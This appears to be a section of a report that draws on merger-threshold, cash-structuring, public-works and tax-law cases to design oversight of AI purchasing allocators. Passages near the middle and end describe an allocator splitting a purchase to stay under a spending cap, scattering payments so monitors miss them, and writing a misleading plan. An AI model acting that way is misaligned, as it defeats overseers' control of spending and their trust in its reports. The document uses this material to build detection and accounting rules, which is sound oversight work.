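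In 2001 an amendment sharply raised the deal size above which companies had to notify regulators. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the amendment to test the assumption with a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change among newly exempt deals with the change among deals whose reporting duties stayed the same. For example, if mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 150 among the newly exempt deals and from 100 to 110 among the others, the method would attribute 40 of the 50 extra mergers in the exempt group to the exemption and the other 10 to whatever affected both groups.

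Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Effectively all of the increase was a response to the weaker scrutiny. Companies had apparently avoided deals they expected the authorities to examine, so counting only blocked mergers would understate the effect of requiring notification.

The threshold moved, and deals that review had deterred went ahead. This differs from bunching because companies did not need to divide or underprice anything. Similarly, if overseers raise an allocator's cap from $50,000 to $100,000, they should look for kinds of purchases that were absent before as well as for larger bills. Changing the cap for only some departments would give them a comparison like Wollmann's.

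Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that a rise in mergers is not evidence of harm to customers. This is fair, since some of those mergers may have cut costs. But Wollmann later found evidence of harm in one industry, dialysis, in *How to Get Away with Merger*. Dialysis patients need frequent treatment and can't travel far for it, so even a cheap acquisition can leave a town with only one provider. Wollmann found that mergers exempt from reporting almost completely avoided enforcement, unlike those large enough to report. The exempt mergers increased concentration and reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospitalizations and deaths.

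A series of such acquisitions closely resembles the twelve payments for the facility. In Wollmann's summary of the dialysis research, the notification threshold is $134 million, and much higher thresholds apply in many cases. A chain that bought eight clinics from eight owners for $20 million each would spend $160 million and might control a whole city, yet no single deal would be large enough to report. The chain has nothing to disguise, because each clinic really is a separate purchase. An authority would miss the pattern if it looked only at the price of each deal instead of adding up all of the chain's purchases in the city.

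Some companies seem to manipulate their deals to avoid notification and review, according to evidence in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the researchers behind the study. After these acquisitions, the share prices of the buyer's competitors rose, and so did product prices. Investors would expect rivals to gain if a merger weakened competition for everyone, and to lose if it only made the buyer more efficient. The share-price evidence is indirect, but together with the higher product prices it makes a reasonably strong case that some evasion harmed customers.

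### Cash deposits and the purpose behind them

United States law requires banks to report a customer's cash transactions when they add up to more than $10,000 in one day, and it bans evading this requirement. A bank must report a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon, but not one who deposits $8,000 on Thursday and $7,000 on Friday, because the total starts again each day.

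A separate offense, called *structuring*, covers deposits split across days. Since 1986 the law has forbidden people to break up cash transactions to evade the report. The Thursday and Friday deposits are therefore legal if the customer runs a shop and banks each day's takings, but criminal if the customer had $15,000 on Thursday and held some back to avoid the report, even though the amounts and dates are the same in both cases.

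In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much prosecutors have to prove about the customer's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought $9,500 checks at one bank after another and paid off $76,000 of his debt.

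Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority read this to mean that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. The majority reasoned that splitting a sum is not always sinister, since someone might make small deposits for fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars, or to hide money from a former spouse. It cited an 1873 case in which the Court had accepted that a person could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by writing two $10 checks. It also mentioned taxpayers who gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day to stay within each year's gift tax allowance. The dissenting justices answered that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already knows that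 the law regulates large cash transactions.

Congress sided with the dissent within the year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that Congress removed the willfulness requirement, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement. A person who splits a deposit for another reason still commits no offense.

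In October 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury agency that collects these reports, applied a similar standard to banks' duty to report suspicious deposits. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must report suspected structuring only if it has information that the customer designed the transactions to evade the rules.

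In testimony in September 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering a higher threshold, with some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Along the southwest border, however, the agency has set a lower one. An order it renewed the same month requires money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in certain areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The agency also encourages them to report customers who appear to split transactions to stay below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). People can still split transactions under the lower threshold, but it takes more work, since $9,000 now requires at least ten transactions.

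### What happened when investigators relied on the pattern

Between 2012 and 2014, Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators seized money from hundreds of people and businesses on suspicion of structuring. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined a random sample of 301 of these investigations. In 278 of them, the auditors could tell where the money came from or whether it had been involved in another crime. In 252 of those 278 cases (91 percent), they found no illegal source and no illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

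Investigators had relied mainly on patterns of transactions. The auditors obtained seizure applications or similar documents for 235 cases. The documents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89 percent of these cases, and transactions on consecutive days in 86 percent. But 29 percent also included transactions above $10,000, which a person determined to avoid reports would not have made. Investigators had used an interview with the owner to justify the seizure in only 3 percent of the cases. They usually asked the owner for an explanation after the seizure, often on the same day.

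The auditors read records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them, or 62 percent, the owner knew about the reporting form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000. The 91 percent figure therefore does not mean that 91 percent of owners were innocent of structuring. Searching for the pattern was a fairly good way to find people who stayed below the threshold on purpose, but a poor way to find the drug dealers and money launderers whom Congress had created the reports to catch. The IRS objected to the auditors' emphasis, pointing out that structuring is illegal wherever the money comes from.

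In 54 of the 229 cases, the auditors considered the owner's explanation reasonable. For example, a business might have made deposits below $10,000 because its insurance policy limited how much cash it could carry, or withdrawn cash to buy stock. In 43 of those 54, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

Only one of the 252 owners whose money had no illegal source took the case as far as a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone except in unusual circumstances. Investigations leading to civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014, which ended just before the announcement, to 22 in fiscal year 2015, though the number had already been declining.

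An overseer who looks for split purchases can make similar mistakes, especially if splitting is rare. Suppose an allocator runs 1,000 projects and splits 10 of them. A test based on the size and timing of payments catches 9 of those 10, but it also flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50 projects. Only about 15 percent of the 59 flagged projects are split, so an overseer who cancelled them all would cancel about 50 honest projects.

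### From people to AI allocators

The human evidence supports three practices that don't depend on human psychology. Overseers can compare spending before and after a cap changes, group payments by what they buy and not just by date, and ask for an explanation before undoing anything. The rates at which people evade thresholds are less useful, because an allocator's reasons for splitting commitments and for holding back differ from people's.

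Splitting takes people effort, and those who are caught can lose money, their reputation or their freedom. Ratzlaf had to go from bank to bank, and he risked prison. An allocator can issue twelve orders in a few seconds, and a fine or a bad reputation affects its choices only if its objective or training accounts for them. It may therefore split where a person would not bother. But it lacks some human motives for splitting, such as favoring a relative with a contract or hiding money from a former spouse. Nobody can say which difference matters more without evidence from allocators themselves.

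A planner can also consider far more ways to divide a sum. If each payment is capped at $50,000, paying $600,000 in twelve payments requires every payment to be exactly $50,000. Thirteen payments in whole thousands of dollars can be arranged in more than two trillion ways, counting order. With twenty-four, the planner can scatter the payments around $25,000, with none just below the cap. An optimizer that only minimizes the number of invoices will tend to pay the maximum each time, so bunching should reveal it. A deliberate evader would scatter its payments, and the usual statistics would miss it.

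Economists can only estimate what people would have done without a rule, but overseers can run the allocator in a simulation with and without the cap, as in the direct test suggested earlier for language models. This lets them identify a split without the thousands of purchases that a bunching study needs. They should repeat the test several times, since the same model may choose differently between runs, and the simulation has to be realistic enough that the allocator behaves as it would in real use.

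A suspicious pattern in real spending can trigger a hold on the next payment while someone reads the plan for the whole purchase. In the example with 59 flagged projects, this might delay about 50 honest ones by a day each. That is acceptable unless the delay is expensive, for example when a supplier's offer expires that evening.

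## Public projects committed in stages, and the rules for judging the whole

Large public projects give better evidence than records of contracts and deposits on whether early payments lead people to finish a project they should have stopped. Those records can't show this because they capture only the moment of payment. Governments usually pay for large projects a year at a time, and the reports, hearings and court rulings show what officials knew at each stage.

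### The Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the U.S. government, first considered damming the Little Tennessee River in 1936, according to a staff report that gives the project's history in the Department of the Interior's case record (1979). In 1942 Congress provided money for a $10.7 million version. The war interrupted the project, but TVA equipped the neighboring Fort Loudoun Dam with generators large enough for the extra water. In 1963 TVA revived the plan as the Tellico Project, now expected to cost $41 million. It didn't compare the reservoir with any other use of the valley, partly because no law required it to. Construction began in 1967, and Congress provided more money every year after that.

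Opponents sued twice. The first lawsuit stopped construction for 21 months, until 1973, when a court accepted TVA's study of the environmental effects. That year a biologist found a three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to make sure that nothing they authorize, fund or carry out threatens the survival of an endangered species.

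TVA maintained that the Act did not cover a project so far along, and the congressional committees that control spending agreed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TVA v. Hill* (1978). They recommended $29 million in 1975 and $9 million in 1976, and told TVA to finish promptly. Construction therefore continued while the government decided whether to protect the fish and during much of the second lawsuit.

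| Date | Event | Share of the project complete |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | Congress passes the Endangered Species Act | Over 50%, according to TVA |
| Late 1975 | The government lists the snail darter as endangered | 70–80%, according to TVA |
| May 1976 | A district court refuses to stop the dam | About 80% |
| January 1977 | An appeals court orders TVA to stop | 90% |
| January 1979 | A federal committee refuses an exemption | 95% |

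In the second lawsuit, the opponents complained that TVA was already bulldozing and clear-cutting trees along the river. The district judge, Taylor (1976), found that the dam would probably endanger the fish but refused to stop it. Of the $78 million spent, $53 million was unrecoverable, and he thought a court should hesitate once a project was "so near completion and so incapable of modification". On this reasoning, an agency improves its legal position by spending faster. The appeals court rejected his reasoning, holding that the harm from losing a species is the same whether a dam is 50 or 90 percent complete. But while it considered the case, it let TVA keep building as long as the dam stayed open.

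The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977) that TVA had obligated about $103 million by February 1977 and needed another $13 million to $19 million. In GAO's *TVA's Tellico Dam*, the auditors advised Congress not to exempt the project until it had assessed the remaining costs and benefits.

In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act prohibited TVA from filling the reservoir, whatever it had already spent. TVA argued that Congress had approved the dam by paying for it every year. The Court disagreed, because legislators who vote for a yearly budget may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. For an allocator, this means overseers who approve twelve payments have not approved the facility by doing so.

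### Ninety-five percent complete and not worth finishing

Congress responded by creating a committee that could exempt a project from the Act, as *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (2011) explains. An exemption needed five of seven votes and a finding that the project had no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives. For Tellico, the main alternative was to remove the earthen part of the dam and develop the valley around a flowing river. The committee's staff compared this alternative with the original project, excluding money already spent.

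| Millions of dollars a year | Finish the reservoir | Develop the river valley |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 6.50 | 5.10 |
| Remaining construction, plus operation | 3.19 | 2.26 |
| Value of the land in private use | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Net result | −0.72 | −1.19 |

The committee unanimously refused the exemption in January 1979. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, said that although the project was "95 percent complete", finishing it "doesn't pay". He thought this reflected badly on the original design. Benefits too small to justify the remaining cost couldn't have justified the full cost.

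Finishing the reservoir would gain $3.31 million a year if the land's value were left out. But TVA could still sell the land for about $40 million, equivalent to $4.03 million a year at the 10 percent rate the staff used. This is the amount recovered by stopping in the completion problem described earlier, and it was larger than the gain from finishing, at least before the cost of removing any of the dam. At a rate below about 8.2 percent for the land, with the other figures unchanged, finishing would have been the better option. According to a report summarized by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1978) five months earlier, comparing benefits with remaining costs gave some support to either option, and the decision maker's values would matter more than the facts.

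The Department of the Interior's official announcement, *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), called the benefits and costs of the two plans "comparable". The staff's totals also left out some things that favored the river, including the valley's archaeological sites and the fish itself. So the committee had good grounds for refusing an exemption, but the evidence that finishing the project would lose money is weaker than Schultze's remark suggests.

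Congress overruled the committee eight months later. A paragraph in a spending bill, *Public Law 96-69* (1979), directed TVA to complete the dam regardless of any other law, and TVA closed the gates that November. Past spending probably helped the dam's case, since Congress's spending committees had repeatedly cited the project's advanced stage. But all of Tennessee's members of Congress wanted the dam, and we can't tell from the record whether they would have given up if it had been only half built. By the committee's figures, stopping was still the better choice, so politics, not the cost of turning back, decided the matter.

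### The Superconducting Super Collider

Congress did stop a much more expensive project in October 1993, the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Pulls the Plug on Super Collider* (1993), it was one-fifth complete and had cost $2 billion. Congress used the $640 million requested for that year's construction to shut it down.

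Eighteen months earlier, when the government had provided about $1.3 billion, GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew. The cancellation shows that $2 billion of past spending doesn't guarantee the rest of the funding, though one case can't refute a prediction about likelihood.

The remaining cost explains part of the difference from Tellico. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put the collider's total cost at more than $11 billion, up from an estimate of $5.3 billion in 1987. Assuming that none of the $2 billion already spent could be recovered, finishing the collider made sense only if it was worth at least the remaining $9 billion. The $2 billion was almost twenty times what had been spent on Tellico by early 1977, but it was less than a fifth of the collider's expected cost, while the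 spending on Tellico was more than four-fifths of the dam's.

Politics mattered here too. *Looking Back* (1993), an American Institute of Physics newsletter article from the week after the vote, listed the federal deficit, poor accounting and a lack of foreign money among the reasons for the cancellation. It noted that the space station had many of the same problems but survived, with more jobs spread over more of the country. An allocator could similarly lock a company into a project by spreading it over many departments, each of which would then resist giving up its part.

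### Escalation without a reason to finish

In the completion problem, a reviewer who ignores past spending may still be right to finish a bad project. *Escalation of commitment*, by contrast, is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it, even when someone new to the decision would stop.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. Business students played the financial officer of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All then saw either good or bad results from the next five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions. After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave the chosen division about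 $13 million on average, compared with a little over $9 million from those who had inherited the choice. Both groups had the same figures, so the remaining cost and the prospects can't explain the difference.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of decades of similar research. It found that people escalated more when they had already spent more and when they were responsible for the original decision. But studies of past spending can confuse its effect with the effect of how much of the project is left. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the amount spent and the share completed separately, and the share completed had a much stronger effect. Favoring nearly finished projects is often sensible, because they usually have less left to pay for.

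The Super Collider vote fits Staw's finding. Of the 113 newly elected House members who voted, 81 opposed the project, and none of them had voted to start it. But AIP notes that many had campaigned on cutting spending, which would explain their votes equally well.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island had both problems. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, traced the project from 1966, when the Long Island Lighting Company announced a plant costing about $75 million, to 1989, when the company agreed to abandon it after spending more than $5 billion. The plant never sold power commercially. Early on, the company expected demand to rise and nuclear electricity to be cheap. As costs rose and local opposition grew, its managers had their own past decisions to defend. By the 1980s, the company had invested so much that writing off the plant might have bankrupted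 the company.

At that point, the company may have had good reason to continue even if its customers would have been better off without the plant. It gave up after New York State agreed to rate increases that let it recover much of the loss, so customers bore most of the cost of abandoning the plant. New managers might have helped in the 1970s, because they would have had no past choices to justify, but replacing the managers in 1988 would have done little about the threat of bankruptcy.

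Writers choose cases like these because they ended badly or dramatically, so the cases can't show how often staged spending makes projects hard to abandon. They also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of money already spent. To estimate that effect, researchers would need a list to which each project was added when it began, including the ones that officials later dropped quietly. A single case can still disprove a general claim, as Tellico does for the idea that a nearly finished project must be worth finishing. The cases also show the points at which someone could have intervened, and lawmakers and courts have made rules for several of those points.

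### Funding a usable project before work begins

The White House budget office's Circular A-11 tells federal agencies to request *full funding* for buildings, equipment and other capital projects, which means Congress funds the entire cost before an agency commits any of the money. An agency may divide a large project only into *useful segments*. Each segment must either be worth its cost even if Congress never funds another, or provide the information needed to decide whether to continue.

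Under this rule, the allocator would have to request all $600,000 before making the first payment, when the overseers could still refuse the whole facility. The allocator could separately request a storage wing that costs $200,000 and would be worth $250,000 by itself, or a survey that might lead the company to cancel the facility.

Congress funded both Tellico and the Super Collider year by year. GAO found that limits on annual funding would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to the collider's cost and lengthen its schedule. The rule would also have exposed a difficulty with the collider's design, since a ring that is only one-fifth built can't accelerate particles around it. Riordan (2016) argues in *A bridge too far* that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable.

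But full funding depends on an accurate first estimate. If Congress had set aside $5.3 billion in 1987 and the project had cost $11 billion, the money would have run out before the halfway point, and Congress would have faced the completion problem with more money already spent. The budget office's rule also doesn't bind Congress, which has paid for aircraft carriers in installments.

A ceiling on a project's total cost at least forces another decision if costs outgrow it. The same law that ordered TVA to finish Tellico provided $52.6 million toward finishing an extension to a Senate office building and capped the building's total cost at $137.7 million. The cap was a form of cumulative accounting, but Congress imposed it late and could raise it by passing another law.

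### No irreversible commitments during a review

TVA's project went from about 80 to 90 percent complete while the appeals court considered whether it was legal. The 1978 amendments to the Endangered Species Act included section 7(d), which limits what an agency can commit while a project is under review. Once the agency has begun the required consultation with government wildlife experts, it may not make any irreversible commitment of resources that would rule out a reasonable alternative. It can still plan, collect data and spend money in ways that leave the alternatives open.

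In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), a federal appeals court applied the rule to two national forests in Oregon. After the government listed a type of salmon as threatened, the Forest Service had to consult about its plans for managing the forests. The court held that timber sales are by their nature irreversible commitments, so the Service could not go ahead with them until it finished consulting.

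The appeals court in the Tellico case had made a similar distinction before section 7(d) existed. It stopped work that could destroy the fish's habitat but let TVA continue with highways and bridges that the area would need with or without the dam. An allocator under review could likewise repair a road that both the old warehouse and the new facility use, but not pour the new facility's foundations.

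This rule is closer to lookahead than to a spending limit, because it depends on which choices a step would eliminate. It would forbid a $500 payment that gives up the only other site, but allow a large purchase of goods that either site could use. However, the ban starts only when consultation starts, so it might not have restrained TVA, which denied that the Act applied to the dam. The rule also covers only commitments of resources, so a company that copied it would have to add events in which the allocator loses an alternative by doing nothing, such as a lease running out.

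### Reviewing connected projects together

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service wanted to build a road into a roadless part of a national forest in Idaho so that companies could log it. The Service assessed the environmental effects of the road alone, found them insignificant, and left the timber sales for later assessments. A federal appeals court required a single study of both, because the sales couldn't take place without the road and the Service wouldn't have built the road without the sales.

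Building the road first changes the later decision about timber sales. Suppose the road costs $10 million, the timber is worth $12 million, and logging does $5 million of damage to fisheries. The whole plan loses $3 million. But a review of the road alone may count the timber's value and leave the damage for later, so the road appears to gain $2 million. Once the road is built, the sales gain $12 million − $5 million = $7 million, so a reviewer would approve them too. The court recognized that the finished road would weigh in favor of sales that the Service might have rejected if it had considered the road and the sales together at the start.

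In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the European Court of Justice considered small projects that different people carry out separately. European law required environmental assessments for projects likely to have significant effects, and let each country set thresholds. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only when the new area covered at least 50 hectares. Developers working six neighboring 45-hectare sites could therefore remove 270 hectares of bog without any assessment. Ireland had assessed no peat extraction projects, although machines had made even small operations destructive.

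The court ruled that Ireland had gone beyond its discretion. A country may use thresholds, but it must consider a project's nature, location and cumulative effect with other projects, and it must not let developers escape assessment by splitting a project. Unlike the Idaho road and timber sales, the peat sites didn't depend on one another. They were connected by their combined damage to the same bogs. The purchasing agents that buy the same component at once are similar, and the court's approach would bring their purchases within one accounting boundary even if nobody had coordinated them.

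### Three tests from tax law

Dividing a deal into steps can change the tax on it, so American courts have long had to decide when several transactions count as one. Under the *step-transaction doctrine*, a court disregards the separate steps and taxes the combined result. Judges have used three tests to decide when the doctrine applies.

Under the *binding commitment* test, courts treat steps as one transaction if the taxpayer was obliged to take the later ones when it took the first. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company distributed about 57 percent of the shares in a new company to its own shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Supreme Court refused to treat the two distributions as one because nothing in 1961 had bound the company to make the second.

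Under the *interdependence* test, a court merges steps if the early ones would have been pointless without the later ones. Under the *end result* test, it merges steps that the taxpayer intended from the start as parts of a single outcome.

Two cases involving McDonald's show how much intention can matter. In each, the owners of a group of restaurants exchanged them for McDonald's shares and sold most of the shares within a year. If the sale counted as part of the exchange, the owners had in effect sold their restaurants for cash. In 1982 a federal appeals court merged the steps because the owners had meant to sell the shares all along. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court found no such plan at the time of the exchange, so it kept the steps separate.

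The tests also disagree about the $600,000 facility, depending on how the allocator buys it.

| How the purchase happens | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract with twelve invoices | One purchase | One purchase | One purchase |
| Twelve separate orders that the allocator planned from the start, for parts useless on their own | Twelve | One | One |
| Twelve agents each order one such part without a common plan | Twelve | One | Twelve |
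| Two halves that are each useful alone, under separate contracts but planned together | Two | Two | One |
| A survey, then construction only if the results are good | Separate | Separate | Separate, unless the allocator had already decided to build |

The binding commitment test is the easiest to apply because overseers only have to read the contracts, but an allocator can get around it by never signing for more than one payment. The end result test catches the twelve planned orders, even when they come from an optimizer that isn't trying to deceive anyone. But it requires evidence of the plan, and the allocator may have kept none or written a misleading plan.

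Interdependence is the best test for enforcing a cap, because overseers can establish it from the facility itself. If six payments buy nothing useful on their own, they count as one commitment with the other six, whatever the allocator intended. The test treats the two useful halves as separate purchases of $300,000 each, which is acceptable if each is worth its price. The full-funding rule would allow the same division. But the test doesn't work very well for the rented facility, since moving stock or retraining staff may be useful even if the company takes none of the other steps.

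Tax courts also have an advantage over overseers because they can wait until a series of steps is complete, treat the steps as one transaction, and increase the tax owed. An overseer who concludes after the twelfth payment that the company has made one $600,000 purchase can't recover any of the money, so the allocator has to disclose its plan before the first payment.

### How far to extend the whole

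Every rule that adds steps together raises the question of which steps to include. A railway may lead to more oil wells at one end and more refining at the other, and those may lead to further projects. Studying all of them takes time, and opponents can usually name another connection the study missed. The first Tellico lawsuit delayed the dam for 21 months before TVA resumed construction.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up this objection in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). The federal board that regulates railways had approved the line after an environmental study. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's decision, an appeals court canceled the approval because it thought the board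 should have examined the effects of oil drilling and refining more extensively.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that judges must give agencies substantial deference about what an environmental study should cover, and that the board did not have to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports. The majority was concerned that long studies and repeated lawsuits were delaying projects and making them more expensive.

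The justices disagreed about how much the decision changed the law. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the majority called it "a course correction of sorts", while Justice Sotomayor, writing for three of the eight justices, thought the result followed from earlier cases. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one.

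The decision doesn't directly overturn *Thomas v. Peterson*. In *Thomas*, one agency planned both the road and the sales, and neither made sense without the other, whereas the railway board had no say over the wells or refineries. But anyone who accuses an agency of splitting a project must now overcome the agency's judgment about where the project ends. They also have less to rely on, because in 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide regulations on connected projects that the *Thomas* court had applied, leaving agencies to follow their own procedures. European law still requires authorities to consider how a project's effects combine with those of other projects.

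Deference is a poor model for a spending cap because it would let the allocator decide which of its payments belong together. Overseers could draw a more useful boundary from Justice Sotomayor's reasoning. She thought the board could leave the drilling and refining out of its review because it had no power to reject the railway over them. Under a similar rule, a company would review together everything its allocator can decide, including all twelve payments and the choice to let the old warehouse lease run out. A supplier's decision to buy vans for the new route would fall outside the review, though it would still add to the exit cost.
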